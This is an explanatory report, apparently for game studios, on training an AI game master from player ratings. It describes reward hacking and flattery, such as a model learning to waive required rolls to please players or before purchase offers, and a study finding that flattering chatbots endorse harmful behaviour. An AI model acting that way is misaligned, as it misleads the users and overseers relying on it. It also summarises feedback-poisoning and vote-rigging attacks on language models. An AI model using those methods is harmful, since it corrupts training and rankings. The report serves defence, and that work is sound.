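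The results for open-ended answers are more reassuring. A storyteller has to produce a false claim unprompted instead of choosing it from two options. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave planted answers 16% of the time.

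The insecure code was different. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If that holds for games, players would find it harder to plant new lore than to encourage cruelty or crude jokes that the storyteller can already write.

Training on the same feedback with DPO produced the planted content in only 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. This effect is far smaller than KTO's, although the paper calls the two comparable. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but it may not succeed against a particular game. They used small models and simulated feedback, and a commercial service may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

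An earlier paper, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gave the attacker more power. It added pairs of answers to two public datasets, making up 1–5% of the data, so that a language model would mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. The poisoned reward models scored the planted answers above the original good ones in 80–95% of comparisons, yet ranked ordinary pairs as accurately as before. In most of the experiments, one round of training on the top-scoring answers then doubled how often the language model produced the content the attacker wanted.

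Players can't normally add their own text to the training data, so a game is less exposed to this attack. But the poisoned answers closely resembled the genuine ones, which made them hard to filter out. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training the reward model and the language model on separate data helped. A studio could similarly fit its reward model to one group of players' ratings and train the storyteller on situations from another group's sessions.

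### Separating helpful users from trolls

Meta worked on this problem when it released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in 2022. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of learning from a mixture of helpers and trolls. The task was to classify sentences as safe or offensive. In most tests, half the users were trolls, and the standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

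Each filter uses a model trained on part of the data to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removes each example where the user's label differs from the model's prediction. Another removes all examples from any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A combined filter removes all examples from the worst users, then removes individual suspicious examples from everyone else.

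| Filter | Error, no trolls | Error, standard trolls | Error, trolls who mark only offensive text as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to reoffend. But every filter in the table made results worse against users who submitted only subtle offensive sentences and labelled them all safe. The model had no correctly labelled examples of that kind to learn from, so it couldn't detect the false labels. A group of players who approve of the same rare kind of bad ruling could cause a similar problem, especially if nobody else has rated rulings of that kind.

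The filters also removed honest contributions, which is why they slightly increased the error when there were no trolls. With standard trolls, only 54% of the examples that the combined filter removed were bad. The experiments were small, with 200 training examples and about ten from each user.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a later Meta study, tested the user filter on 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of BlenderBot 3's messages. Removing unreliable users raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 ratings from paid annotators instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. Paid annotators also supplied the correct answers for the test, which probably favoured the model trained on their ratings. Even so, a small studio may get more from paying for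 expert grades than from building an elaborate troll filter.

Users who behaved badly in conversation still gave informative ratings. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because the safety system flagged more than 5% of the messages. In those conversations, annotators judged 80.9% of the messages users liked to be good, compared with 76.6% of the messages users hadn't rated. The gap was wider in ordinary conversations, at 91.7% against 84.8%. In a game, a player who swears at the game master after a fall may be right that the ruling was wrong.

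### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that can help sell a model, which creates a financial incentive to manipulate it. Two studies in 2025 tested how easily someone could do so, using simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempt.

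*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy and then vote for it every time. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker would have needed about 206,000 interactions to cast them because the site rarely showed that model. Raising the last of 129 models by four places took only 381 votes, because fewer people had voted on the models near the bottom. Players don't have to search for their target, because they always know which ruling they are rating.

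Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method, which also uses votes between other models. These votes can help the chosen model because the ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which links all the models' scores through their comparisons. After 20,000 manipulated votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only when the chosen model appeared. If a studio fits one reward model to many kinds of decision, ratings of other decisions can similarly affect how it scores rulings, so the studio can't protect its rulings just by watching the ratings of rulings.

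The studies tested several defences:

- **Suspending users who keep casting the same vote** removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. An attacker could get round it by casting random votes in between.
- **Comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns** caught attackers who voted randomly when their chosen model was absent. Attackers who copied the public ranking in those cases escaped. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes cut detection to 20% and cost the attacker less than 15% of the gain.
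- **Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking** made the copycats easier to catch, but it also made the ranking less useful to everyone else.
- **Discarding votes for the model that usually loses** reduced the manipulation without stopping it. Even the strictest version still let the best attacks gain six or seven places.

Discarding unlikely votes can seriously distort the results by removing honest ones. Suppose 75% of players honestly prefer a rescue at the bridge and 25% prefer a collapse. A filter that rejects any vote against an option with more than a 70% chance of winning would discard every new vote for the collapse. The rescue would then have 100% of the votes the filter kept, instead of 75%.

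*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that a well-funded attacker can't be stopped entirely, so the aim should be to raise the cost. For *N* actions, with a limit of *m* per account, the cost is roughly

(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of each action + set-up cost

Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and limiting how often each user can vote lowers *m*. In the invented example, if a game account costs $10, sending 50 thumbs-down from five accounts costs $50. If each account counts only once, the same effect takes 50 accounts and costs $500. In a free game, extra accounts might cost almost nothing, so the studio would have to require something else, such as several hours of play before an account's ratings count.

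### What it costs to make lying pointless

Instead of catching liars, a studio could try to combine ratings so that nobody gains by lying. A method with this property is called strategyproof. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing RLHF methods for groups with different preferences don't have it. One of their examples translates easily to a game with two players. The first cares only about fighting and the second only about puzzles. The storyteller can offer a mixed scene or a pure fight, and picks whichever has the higher total value:

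| | Mixed scene | Pure fight |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first player | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second player | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Value that the first player reports after pretending to hate puzzles | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from the mixed scene to the fight. The first player gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

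Complete resistance also greatly reduces the average value a method can guarantee. With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average value, which is 0.5% for 200 players. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. A storyteller that follows one player can make the other 199 miserable, and one restricted to two endings may never offer the ending that everybody wants. The 1/*k* limit is a worst case over all possible preferences, so it doesn't predict the result in a typical game.

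Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method relies on the median. Suppose five players want danger levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the player who wants 7 claims to want 10, the mean rises to 5.6 but the median stays at 5. The players who want less danger can't lower the median by exaggerating either.

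The full method estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error for each feature of a decision. It takes the median rater's preference on each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. Let *d* be the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons from each rater. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the bounds are

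gain from lying: √(d/n)

loss of quality: √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More comparisons from each rater reduce both. More raters reduce the first part of the quality loss but increase the second, so the guarantee works best with a moderate number of raters who each give many comparisons. But a game usually has thousands of players who each give only a few thumbs up or down. If each player gives 20 comparisons and decisions have 100 features, √(d/n) is about 2.2, and the guarantee is of little practical use.

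The method also assumes that each player's enjoyment is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can change any feature without affecting the others. A storyteller can't always do that, because more danger at the bridge usually means less comfort.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler methods that are fully strategyproof when preferences have this weighted form. One holds a separate vote on each decision and ignores how strongly anyone feels, so exaggerating achieves nothing, but a majority with mild preferences can still outvote people who care far more. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preferences. In the example with two players, it would choose the pure fight or the mixed scene with equal probability, for an average total of 0.875.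 That is worse than the honest total of 1.0 but better than the 0.75 that results from the lie.

These methods take each person's reported preferences as given, but a studio has to infer preferences from a few ratings, so the methods are most useful for questions a game can ask directly. For example, players at a table could each enter a preferred danger level before the session, and the game could use the median.

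### Choosing defences without silencing honest players

A cap on ratings per account should come first because it needs no judgement about who is lying. With a limit of ten ratings per account in each training run, an attacker using the method in *LLM Hypnosis* would need ten accounts instead of one to supply 100 malicious examples. The drawback is that keen players' honest ratings count for less. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing a rate limit on normal users' activity, for instance the median, but a limit at the median would affect half of all honest users. A game could set a much higher limit for collecting ratings and apply a stricter one when it trains the model.

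Trust weights give some players more influence than others, and they depend heavily on what counts as trustworthy. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

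With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive player picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while one who chooses at random picks it 50% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 50 comparisons, more than most players will give.

The bigger problem is that they assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone. If the stronger storyteller also writes gentler stories, a careful player who likes danger may choose the weaker one and look inattentive. A dishonest player can answer these comparisons carefully but lie about the rulings that matter to them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ, and a game could similarly calculate trust separately for each difficulty mode.

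*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to reward honesty by giving truthful workers more influence or payment over the long run. This might deter a player who wants more lenient rulings for years to come, but probably not one who is rating in protest and about to cancel their subscription.

Anomaly detection produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 raters are manipulating the game. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest players will flag 90 manipulators and 99 honest people. The Chatbot Arena study used a 1% threshold of this kind. It is therefore better to review an account than to delete its ratings just because it was flagged.

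Those 99 players won't be a random sample, since the test flags unusual ratings. If 30% of players like danger and the rest like comfort, a model trained on everyone's choices will predict the comfortable ending. A filter that removes players who often disagree with its predictions could then remove most of the 30%, and the next model would be even less likely to offer them what they like. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk. Ghafouri and colleagues removed them to exclude answers that didn't reflect real opinions, but a studio can't assume that everyone it filters out lacks a real opinion.

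Before using any filter, the studio should check whose ratings it would remove. It can compare the share of ratings removed in each difficulty mode and have a person read a sample of them. It can also train the model with and without a suspicious group's ratings and compare the rulings on the same situations. If the rulings barely change, the studio can keep the ratings and avoid the risk of discarding honest players' ratings.

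If a studio waits before training on ratings, it has time to run these checks. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes training in successive large batches instead of updating the model while people used it. A delay also makes it harder for manipulators to learn which tactics work, and a burst of protest votes is easier to recognise once the argument has passed. But a delay doesn't stop a patient attacker, and the Meta and Cursor teams had good reasons to train on recent data. A delay of a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise for a game that updates its model every month or two.

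Random audits work best for rulings because an expert can judge the ruling without guessing the player's motive. If 50 players reject a call for a roll at the chasm and the rules clearly require one, the studio shouldn't train the model to waive it, whether the players were lying, protesting or disappointed. Random samples can miss a small rating campaign, though, so the studio should also audit the ratings that most affect training.

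If experienced game masters choose the rulings that the model is trained to prefer, a malicious thumbs-down wastes a reviewer's time but can't determine what the model learns. No rulebook settles story choices, so there the studio must rely more on account caps and on keeping different kinds of players separate. It can still exclude narration that mostly repeats what the player typed from training, since approval of that text is weak evidence about the storyteller and gives players an easy way to plant a slogan.

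## Testing, releasing and updating the model in a commercial game

Instead of fine-tuning, a studio with a few thousand ratings can write several sets of instructions (prompts) for the game master, or license several models, and use the ratings to pick the one players like best. Neither option changes a model's weights, so undoing a bad choice takes minutes, and staff can read the chosen instructions before using them. Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that instructions don't reliably produce, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights, and the studio has to repeat the work whenever it moves to another base model.

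### Using ratings to choose prompts and models

AI Dungeon has two options, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, that switch randomly between several models to reduce repetition. The developers choose the models based on player feedback, engagement and retention. They don't list the models because the mix changes with their experiments, and they give no figures for how much their choices have improved play.

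Randomly switching between models makes their ratings easier to compare, because the same players rate several models under similar conditions. It also makes it harder to tell which model affected retention, since a player who returns next week has played with all of them. Switching suits narration better than rulings. Error rates differed widely between models in the Call of Cthulhu test, so a game that switched among them would be much stricter on some turns than on others. A studio could use one model for all rulings and several for narration.

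Choosing among prompts takes fewer ratings than fine-tuning, but the best score may be due to luck. Suppose a studio collects 100 ratings for each of eight prompts, and the true approval rate is 60% for all of them. The highest-scoring prompt will show about 67% approval on average by chance, so the studio should test that prompt again on new ratings. A prompt that tells the game master to be generous may also score highest because players like succeeding, but this generosity is easier to notice in a written instruction than in a model's weights.

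In a 2025 student project at Stanford University, Dagne used ratings to improve prompts automatically. Visitors to a website described a game, a language model wrote the code, and people played the game and rated it from 0 to 10. A second model, the rewriter, expanded short requests such as "Make a ghost game" into detailed specifications covering physics, camera, visuals and sound. Games made from the original requests had an average rating of 2.5, compared with 8.3 for games made using the last of seven versions of the rewriter.

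Players clearly gave the later games higher ratings, but learning from ratings may not have caused the improvement. The versions came one after another, and each had only 38 to 60 training examples and focused on a different aspect of a game. The players and the games they asked for may also have changed.

A more basic problem is that the scoring function in the paper's printed code returns the old game's stored rating whatever new prompt the rewriter produces. The optimiser is supposed to try different instructions and keep those that lead to better games, but every instruction gets the same score on the same example. If the website ran this code, the optimiser couldn't have used the ratings to identify better instructions, and much of the gain probably came from asking for longer specifications.

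Even with a working scoring function, a rise in ratings after training on them would show only that the system had learned to earn higher ratings. To find out whether the games were better, Dagne would have needed a measure the optimiser didn't use, such as a blind comparison by people who hadn't rated the earlier games.

Fine-tuning makes sense when a fault persists after the studio has tried better instructions and other models. AI Dungeon's developer used DPO on two models, Muse and Harbinger, to reduce clichés, which are hard to remove by listing them in a prompt. The case for fine-tuning a model to make rulings is weaker, because ordinary software can do much of that work.

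### Letting code handle the dice

D20 Adventures is a free, open-source game with an AI game master and rules based on the fifth edition of Dungeons & Dragons. On the game's *About* page, its creator recalls finishing a narrative version with very light rules and finding it much less fun than Baldur's Gate 3, a big-budget computer role-playing game. The AI game master now has to follow the rules, including those for attacks, spells and hiding.

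D20 Bench's *Inspire and Thrust* reproduces part of the model's instructions. The model picks the type of check, its difficulty and whether circumstances help or hinder the character. The game rolls the dice and adds the character's bonus. The difficulty must be 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. For some obstacles, such as a padlock, the adventure's author has already set it.

A similar division for the leap across the chasm would leave ratings much less to corrupt:

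| Part of the turn | Who decides | What training on ratings could change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the character has a rope | Code | Nothing |
| The roll and the character's bonus | Code | Nothing |
| Damage and remaining health | Code | Nothing |
| Whether the leap needs a roll | Model | It could waive the roll |
| Difficulty | Model, from a fixed list | It could choose an easier level |
| Description of the result | Model | It could play down the injury |

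Models are also unreliable at keeping these records. PsyPost reports that language models playing Dungeons & Dragons made more mistakes about health and position as the game went on, and might attack an enemy that was already defeated. UC San Diego describes an experiment that paired models with a rules engine to reduce such errors. Andariel points out that the Belgian game master also leaves damage, positions and dice to software. The game master attaches notes about past events to squares on the map, so a broken chest stays broken even when the storyteller's summary no longer includes it.

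The choices left to the model still greatly affect a player's chance of success. A character with a bonus of 3 needs to roll at least 12 to meet a difficulty of 15, which is a 45% chance. At a difficulty of 10, the character needs only a 7, which is a 70% chance. A model trained to please players could make the game much easier by lowering the difficulty one level. The studio can track the average difficulty the model sets for similar obstacles, or have the adventure's author set each difficulty in advance.

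Code can't judge every plan a player invents, and it won't correct prejudice in the judgements left to the model. The Belgian judge refused to let a female character explore alone, which broke no rule about dice or health that code could check. Berlaimont and colleagues also tested players' attempts to insert a line, in the format of the system's data, that marked their own action as valid. The software should take the verdict only from the model's reply and check the facts behind it, such as whether the character has a rope. A persuasive player may still get a wrong verdict from the model, so the studio has to test the model's judgement too.

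### Testing rulings with known answers

D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* tests models on 48 single rulings and five scripted adventures, with three runs of each. In one test, a bard sings to encourage a companion and then thrusts a rapier at a thug. The correct ruling is an attack roll against the thug, plus Bardic Inspiration (a bard's power to help an ally) for the companion as a bonus action. A reply fails if it adds any other bonus action or uses a difficulty outside a fixed list.

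The model replies in a structured format, and a program, rather than a second language model, compares the reply with the correct answer. This avoids the bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts that the research organisation RAND reports in existing methods of grading with language models.

The table shows the overall scores, two of the five categories, and the time and price per player action:

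| Model | Overall score | Adventures finished cleanly | Correct when it should say no | Median wait | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 93% | 100% | 26.1 s | 10¢ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 93 | 87% | 100% | 16.8 s | 10¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 87% | 100% | 4.3 s | 8.0¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89 | 80% | 100% | 3.5 s | 4.0¢ |
| Qwen4 Max | 86 | 73% | 100% | 9.4 s | 1.7¢ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84 | 73% | 97% | 4.1 s | 0.1¢ |
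| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 78 | 60% | 100% | 10.4 s | 6.9¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 73% | 82% | 6.3 s | 0.2¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69 | 53% | 92% | 5.9 s | 0.2¢ |

The top three places are uncertain. The overall scores fit a formula that gives the adventures and the rulings equal weight, although there are only 15 adventure runs per model and 144 ruling runs. One more failed adventure would lower a model's overall score by about three points, enough to move Grok 4.7 from first place to third.

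The perfect scores for saying no are encouraging, but they come from only three runs each of 13 situations, such as a player haggling over a fixed price or using equipment the character doesn't own. A model that gave in 7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all 39 runs. The benchmark also uses D20 Adventures' own engine and test suite, so it is less "independent" than its title suggests.

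Some of the D20 Adventures answers won't apply to another game. For example, D20 Adventures tells the model to prefer no roll unless there is concrete uncertainty, opposition or risk, while a harsher game may need more rolls. A studio can copy the method but should write its own rulings, including plenty in which the correct answer goes against the player.

A model's overall accuracy can rise even as it becomes more lenient. Suppose 400 test situations require a roll and 400 don't. The old version gets 380 of the first group and 368 of the second right, while the new version gets 364 and 388. Overall accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94%, but the share of required rolls that the model waives rises from 5% to 9%. The studio should report accuracy separately for the two groups.

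In the Call of Cthulhu benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that even when models correctly called for a roll, they named the wrong skill 5.64% of the time on average. A test should therefore check the choice of skill, which matters to a character who climbs well but jumps badly. Some Claude models declined to answer a total of 43 items, mostly about medicine, so the test should count refusals as well as wrong answers. The studio should test each situation in both plain and persuasive wording. It should also keep the test items out of training and replace some of them regularly, or staff may gradually tune the model to the test.

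### Blind review and a live trial

Experienced game masters can judge story choices that have no fixed right answer, such as whether to introduce a stranger with a lantern. They can compare how the old and new versions of the model continue the same logged scene, without knowing which version wrote which continuation or how players rated either one. If the versions are equally good, the new one should win between 86 and 114 of 200 comparisons about 95% of the time. If it wins 125, that would be good evidence that the game masters prefer it.

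Reviewers should judge rulings separately from narration, because a vivid description can distract from a bad decision. *Setting the DC*, a paper on simulated Dungeons & Dragons combat, warns that a model can write in the right style without choosing the best action.

A version that passes its tests can go to 1% of players, then 10%, then half, with the old version kept running for comparison. The studio should assign whole parties to a version at random, since players at one table share every ruling. It can use a reward model to screen versions beforehand, as Meta did when it predicted changes in heart reactions, but it shouldn't release a version that fails a test just because its predicted rating is high.

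A live trial in a game with few players can detect only large effects. If 30% of players normally return the next week, a standard sample-size calculation shows that detecting a fall to 29% takes about 33,000 players in each group, and detecting a fall to 25% takes about 1,250. Randomising by party raises both numbers, because friends tend to leave together.

Speed can also affect the result. In the Composer trial described earlier, Jackson and colleagues reported fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but the new version was also 10.3% faster, and some users may just have liked the shorter wait. A game studio can separate the effect of speed from that of other changes by adding a small delay to the faster version during the trial.

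### Conditions for blocking a release or rolling it back

Training on ratings should raise ratings, so higher ratings can't make up for failures elsewhere. The studio should write down its conditions before the trial starts, while nobody yet has a favourable result to defend. The thresholds below are invented:

| Measure | Block the release if | Roll back the live version if |
|---|---|---|
| Required rolls waived | More than 5% of fixed test rulings | More than 10% of a weekly expert sample |
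| Narration that contradicts the dice or game state | More than 0.5% of test turns | More than 1% of live turns |
| Risky attempts dropped after the game master's reply | – | The share rises by half compared with the old version |
| Rulings that change with the character's sex or the player's profile | They change more often than in ordinary reruns | A review of complaints confirms a pattern |
| Median wait | More than 6 seconds | More than 10 seconds for an hour |

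The third measure can't be tested before release because it depends on how real players respond, which is a good reason to keep the first stage of the trial small.

A long list of release conditions would cause too many false alarms. If a studio checks 20 unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, a good version has a 64% chance of failing at least one. It is better to let only a few measures block a release and to investigate when any of the others fail.

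A rollback has to restore the old instructions and rule files along with the old weights. It also has to handle games that players saved under the new version. For example, if the new game master promised a player a castle, the old one has to be given a record of that promise. A studio should rehearse the rollback before release, given that OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o.

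### Ranked matches and running campaigns

Two players competing for a ranking need the same game master. A system that switches between models, like AI Dungeon's Dynamic options, would be unfair in a ranked match, and so would an A/B test that gave opponents different versions. A trial should assign each match to one version and keep the results off the main leaderboard. The simplest approach is to use one version, with the same instructions and settings, for a whole season.

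Both players in a duel should also get the same amount of memory. In AI Dungeon, Dynamic Small uses up to 4,000 tokens of text for free players and up to 32,000 for those on the higher subscription tiers. That is an ordinary way to charge for a solo story, but in a duel the paying player's game master could take account of an earlier promise that no longer fit in the other game master's memory.

Even rulings from a single version of the model vary at random. If one player needs a 12 to cross the chasm and an opponent needs only a 9 five minutes later, the first player has a fair complaint. The game can store the first ruling with that location and reuse it until the facts change.

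Long campaigns need the same consistency over months. A player may have bought a rope because the previous version of the game master was strict about crossing chasms. The studio could keep each campaign on its original version, but that means running several old models at once. A cheaper option is to save important rulings and promises in the game state, pass them to the new model, and switch versions at the end of a chapter after notifying the players.

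Before switching to a new version, the studio can replay logged situations from running campaigns. It should first run the old version twice to see how often its rulings change by chance. If 4% change between those runs and 11% change with the new version, the update probably accounts for most of the difference. Staff can then read the changed rulings and decide which are corrections.

### Replacing the base model

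A studio usually can't transfer fine-tuning from one model to another. AI Dungeon first made Muse by fine-tuning a small model from Mistral, then applied the same techniques to the much larger Llama 3.3 to make Nova. It has since fine-tuned newer models from Mistral and Google.

A newer model may also be worse at a game's rulings. In the Call of Cthulhu test, the overall error rate was 14.34% for GPT-5, 18.17% for GPT-5.4 and 7.18% for GPT-5.5. A studio that switched at each release would have had a more lenient game master, then a much stricter one. Each replacement should go through the full release test, including a run with the old instructions.

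The logged situations, the experts' choices and the test rulings will stay useful longest, because the studio can use them with any model. Before fine-tuning a new model, the studio should compare it with the old fine-tuned one. If the new model already does better, it may not need fine-tuning.

Studios that can download a model's weights can choose when to replace it. AI Dungeon still offers Wayfarer Small 2, whose training data ends in April 2024. A studio that rents a model through another company's service may lose access when that company retires it.

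Cost is a common reason to change models. At D20 Bench's prices, a session of 40 actions costs about $4 with Grok 4.7 and 4 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Waiting time totals about 17 minutes with Grok and less than three with DeepSeek. Both totals increase if the game sends every action to a separate judge before the storyteller, as the Belgian system does. Fine-tuning a small model may be worthwhile if it can match a larger one's rulings at a fraction of the price.

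Ratings of the old model's decisions are still useful, but the studio should reweight them before combining them with new ones. Suppose the old version forbade a leap 5% of the time and the new one forbids it 20% of the time. To estimate how players would rate the new version, an analyst can count each old rating of that ruling four times, since 0.20/0.05 = 4. This works only if players would still rate the same ruling the same way. It also works poorly for narration, because the new model may never write the old model's sentences. The studio should leave out ratings of any rule it has since changed.

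### How fast Cursor retrains

Cursor avoids most of this problem by collecting new data after every update. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or reject it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing an updated model and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

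In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It is trained with a method called policy gradient, whose basic formula requires decisions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor releases updates often.

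The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have risen by only about 1% if the number of requests stayed the same. Users had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which is an improvement for a programming tool. Developers could use the same reward to teach a game companion when to offer advice, but they can't use it for a game master's rulings, because the game master has to respond whenever a player tries something, such as a leap.

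Even if a game collected enough ratings for this schedule, experienced game masters would not have time to review each version. Cursor relies on automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, before it releases Composer. GitHub updates a similar feature in its Copilot programming tool less often, and says it has shipped several major updates since launching the feature in February.

Rapid updates can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the model waives 5% of required rolls, and each update raises that share by half a percentage point. With 400 test situations, no single increase would be distinguishable from chance, but after ten updates the share would be 10%. The studio should compare every new version with a fixed older version as well as with the one just before it.

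Jackson and colleagues argue in their account of Composer that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users want to get things done and will reject bad work that a benchmark might accept. That is plausible for programming, where broken code causes trouble for the person who accepted it, but the argument is much weaker for a game master, because players have little reason to complain about rulings that wrongly help them. A studio that updates the model every month or two can check for such rulings before each release.

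## Consent, law and commercial incentives

A studio also has little reason to correct a ruling that wrongly helps players if those players then stay longer and spend more. The studio decides which of these outcomes the game master learns to increase, and players usually do not know that their ratings and play logs are used to train it.

### How the price of a turn changes the incentive

Ratings show whether players were satisfied, but a studio's income depends on whether they return and what they buy. Satisfaction and income usually go together, since few people keep paying for a game they dislike. They can conflict when a scene reaches a natural end, such as when the party goes to bed, because a game master trained to prolong play may introduce a new threat where a good one would let the scene end.

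The strength of this incentive depends on how the studio charges. Valve's *Content Survey*, a page for developers who sell through the company's Steam store, suggests covering the running cost of live AI with a higher price for the game, small payments for each interaction, a subscription, or a one-off purchase that unlocks unlimited use. With a single price, every extra turn costs the studio money. At the $4 a session that D20 Bench's prices imply for Grok 4.7, five sessions would use up a $20 sale. If the studio charges for each interaction instead, it earns money from every extra turn, including one in which the player only answers "Are you sure you want to leap?"

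### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used users' behaviour to make its chatbots more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that Chai had fine-tuned on novels. It generated four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose one. Chai used the engagement data to train the reward model and did not use it to change the chatbot's weights.

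The reward model learned from conversations that users had already had. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai gave each version, and a baseline without a reward model, to a separate group of new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
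|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points and are relative to the baseline. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% stayed with one.

Of the three versions, the one with the longest conversations kept the fewest users. A studio that tracked only session length would have picked the wrong version even for commercial purposes. The paper's opening summary mentions gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results tables is 51%.

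Star ratings were much less useful to Chai. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted three stars or more raised it by about 10%. Either the ratings carried little information, or they measured something other than the wish to keep talking. Irvine and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no separate measure of enjoyment and assumed that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves.

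### Engagement as a target since 2023

Later work has made that assumption harder to defend. Meta's role-play team declined to train directly on predicted reactions, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises a Stanford study of how flattering models affect users. In the study, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right, yet users trusted such models more and wanted to use them again.

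The study concerned real-life advice, and a game narrator does far less harm by praising a player's bad plan to rob a dragon. But the study shows that people can be more eager to return to a model that serves them worse.

Chai's results suggest that engagement data still has a modest use. Requests for a new reply predicted retention better than conversation length did, probably because they mark replies that users disliked. A studio could use these requests to find bad narration without rewarding the game master for keeping players at the screen.

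### A generous ruling before a purchase offer

Suppose a game opens a shop after the chasm scene and offers climbing gear for $10. In this invented example, 6% of players who land safely buy the gear, compared with 2% of those who fall. The rules call for a roll with a 45% chance of success. Average income per player is then

- with the roll: 0.45 × $0.60 + 0.55 × $0.20 = $0.38
- with a free success: $0.60

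Suppose the studio counts each dollar as one unit of reward and trains with a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1. If the starting model waives the roll 10% of the time, the best policy under that penalty waives it about 50% of the time before a purchase offer. Where the ruling doesn't affect sales, the rate stays at 10%.

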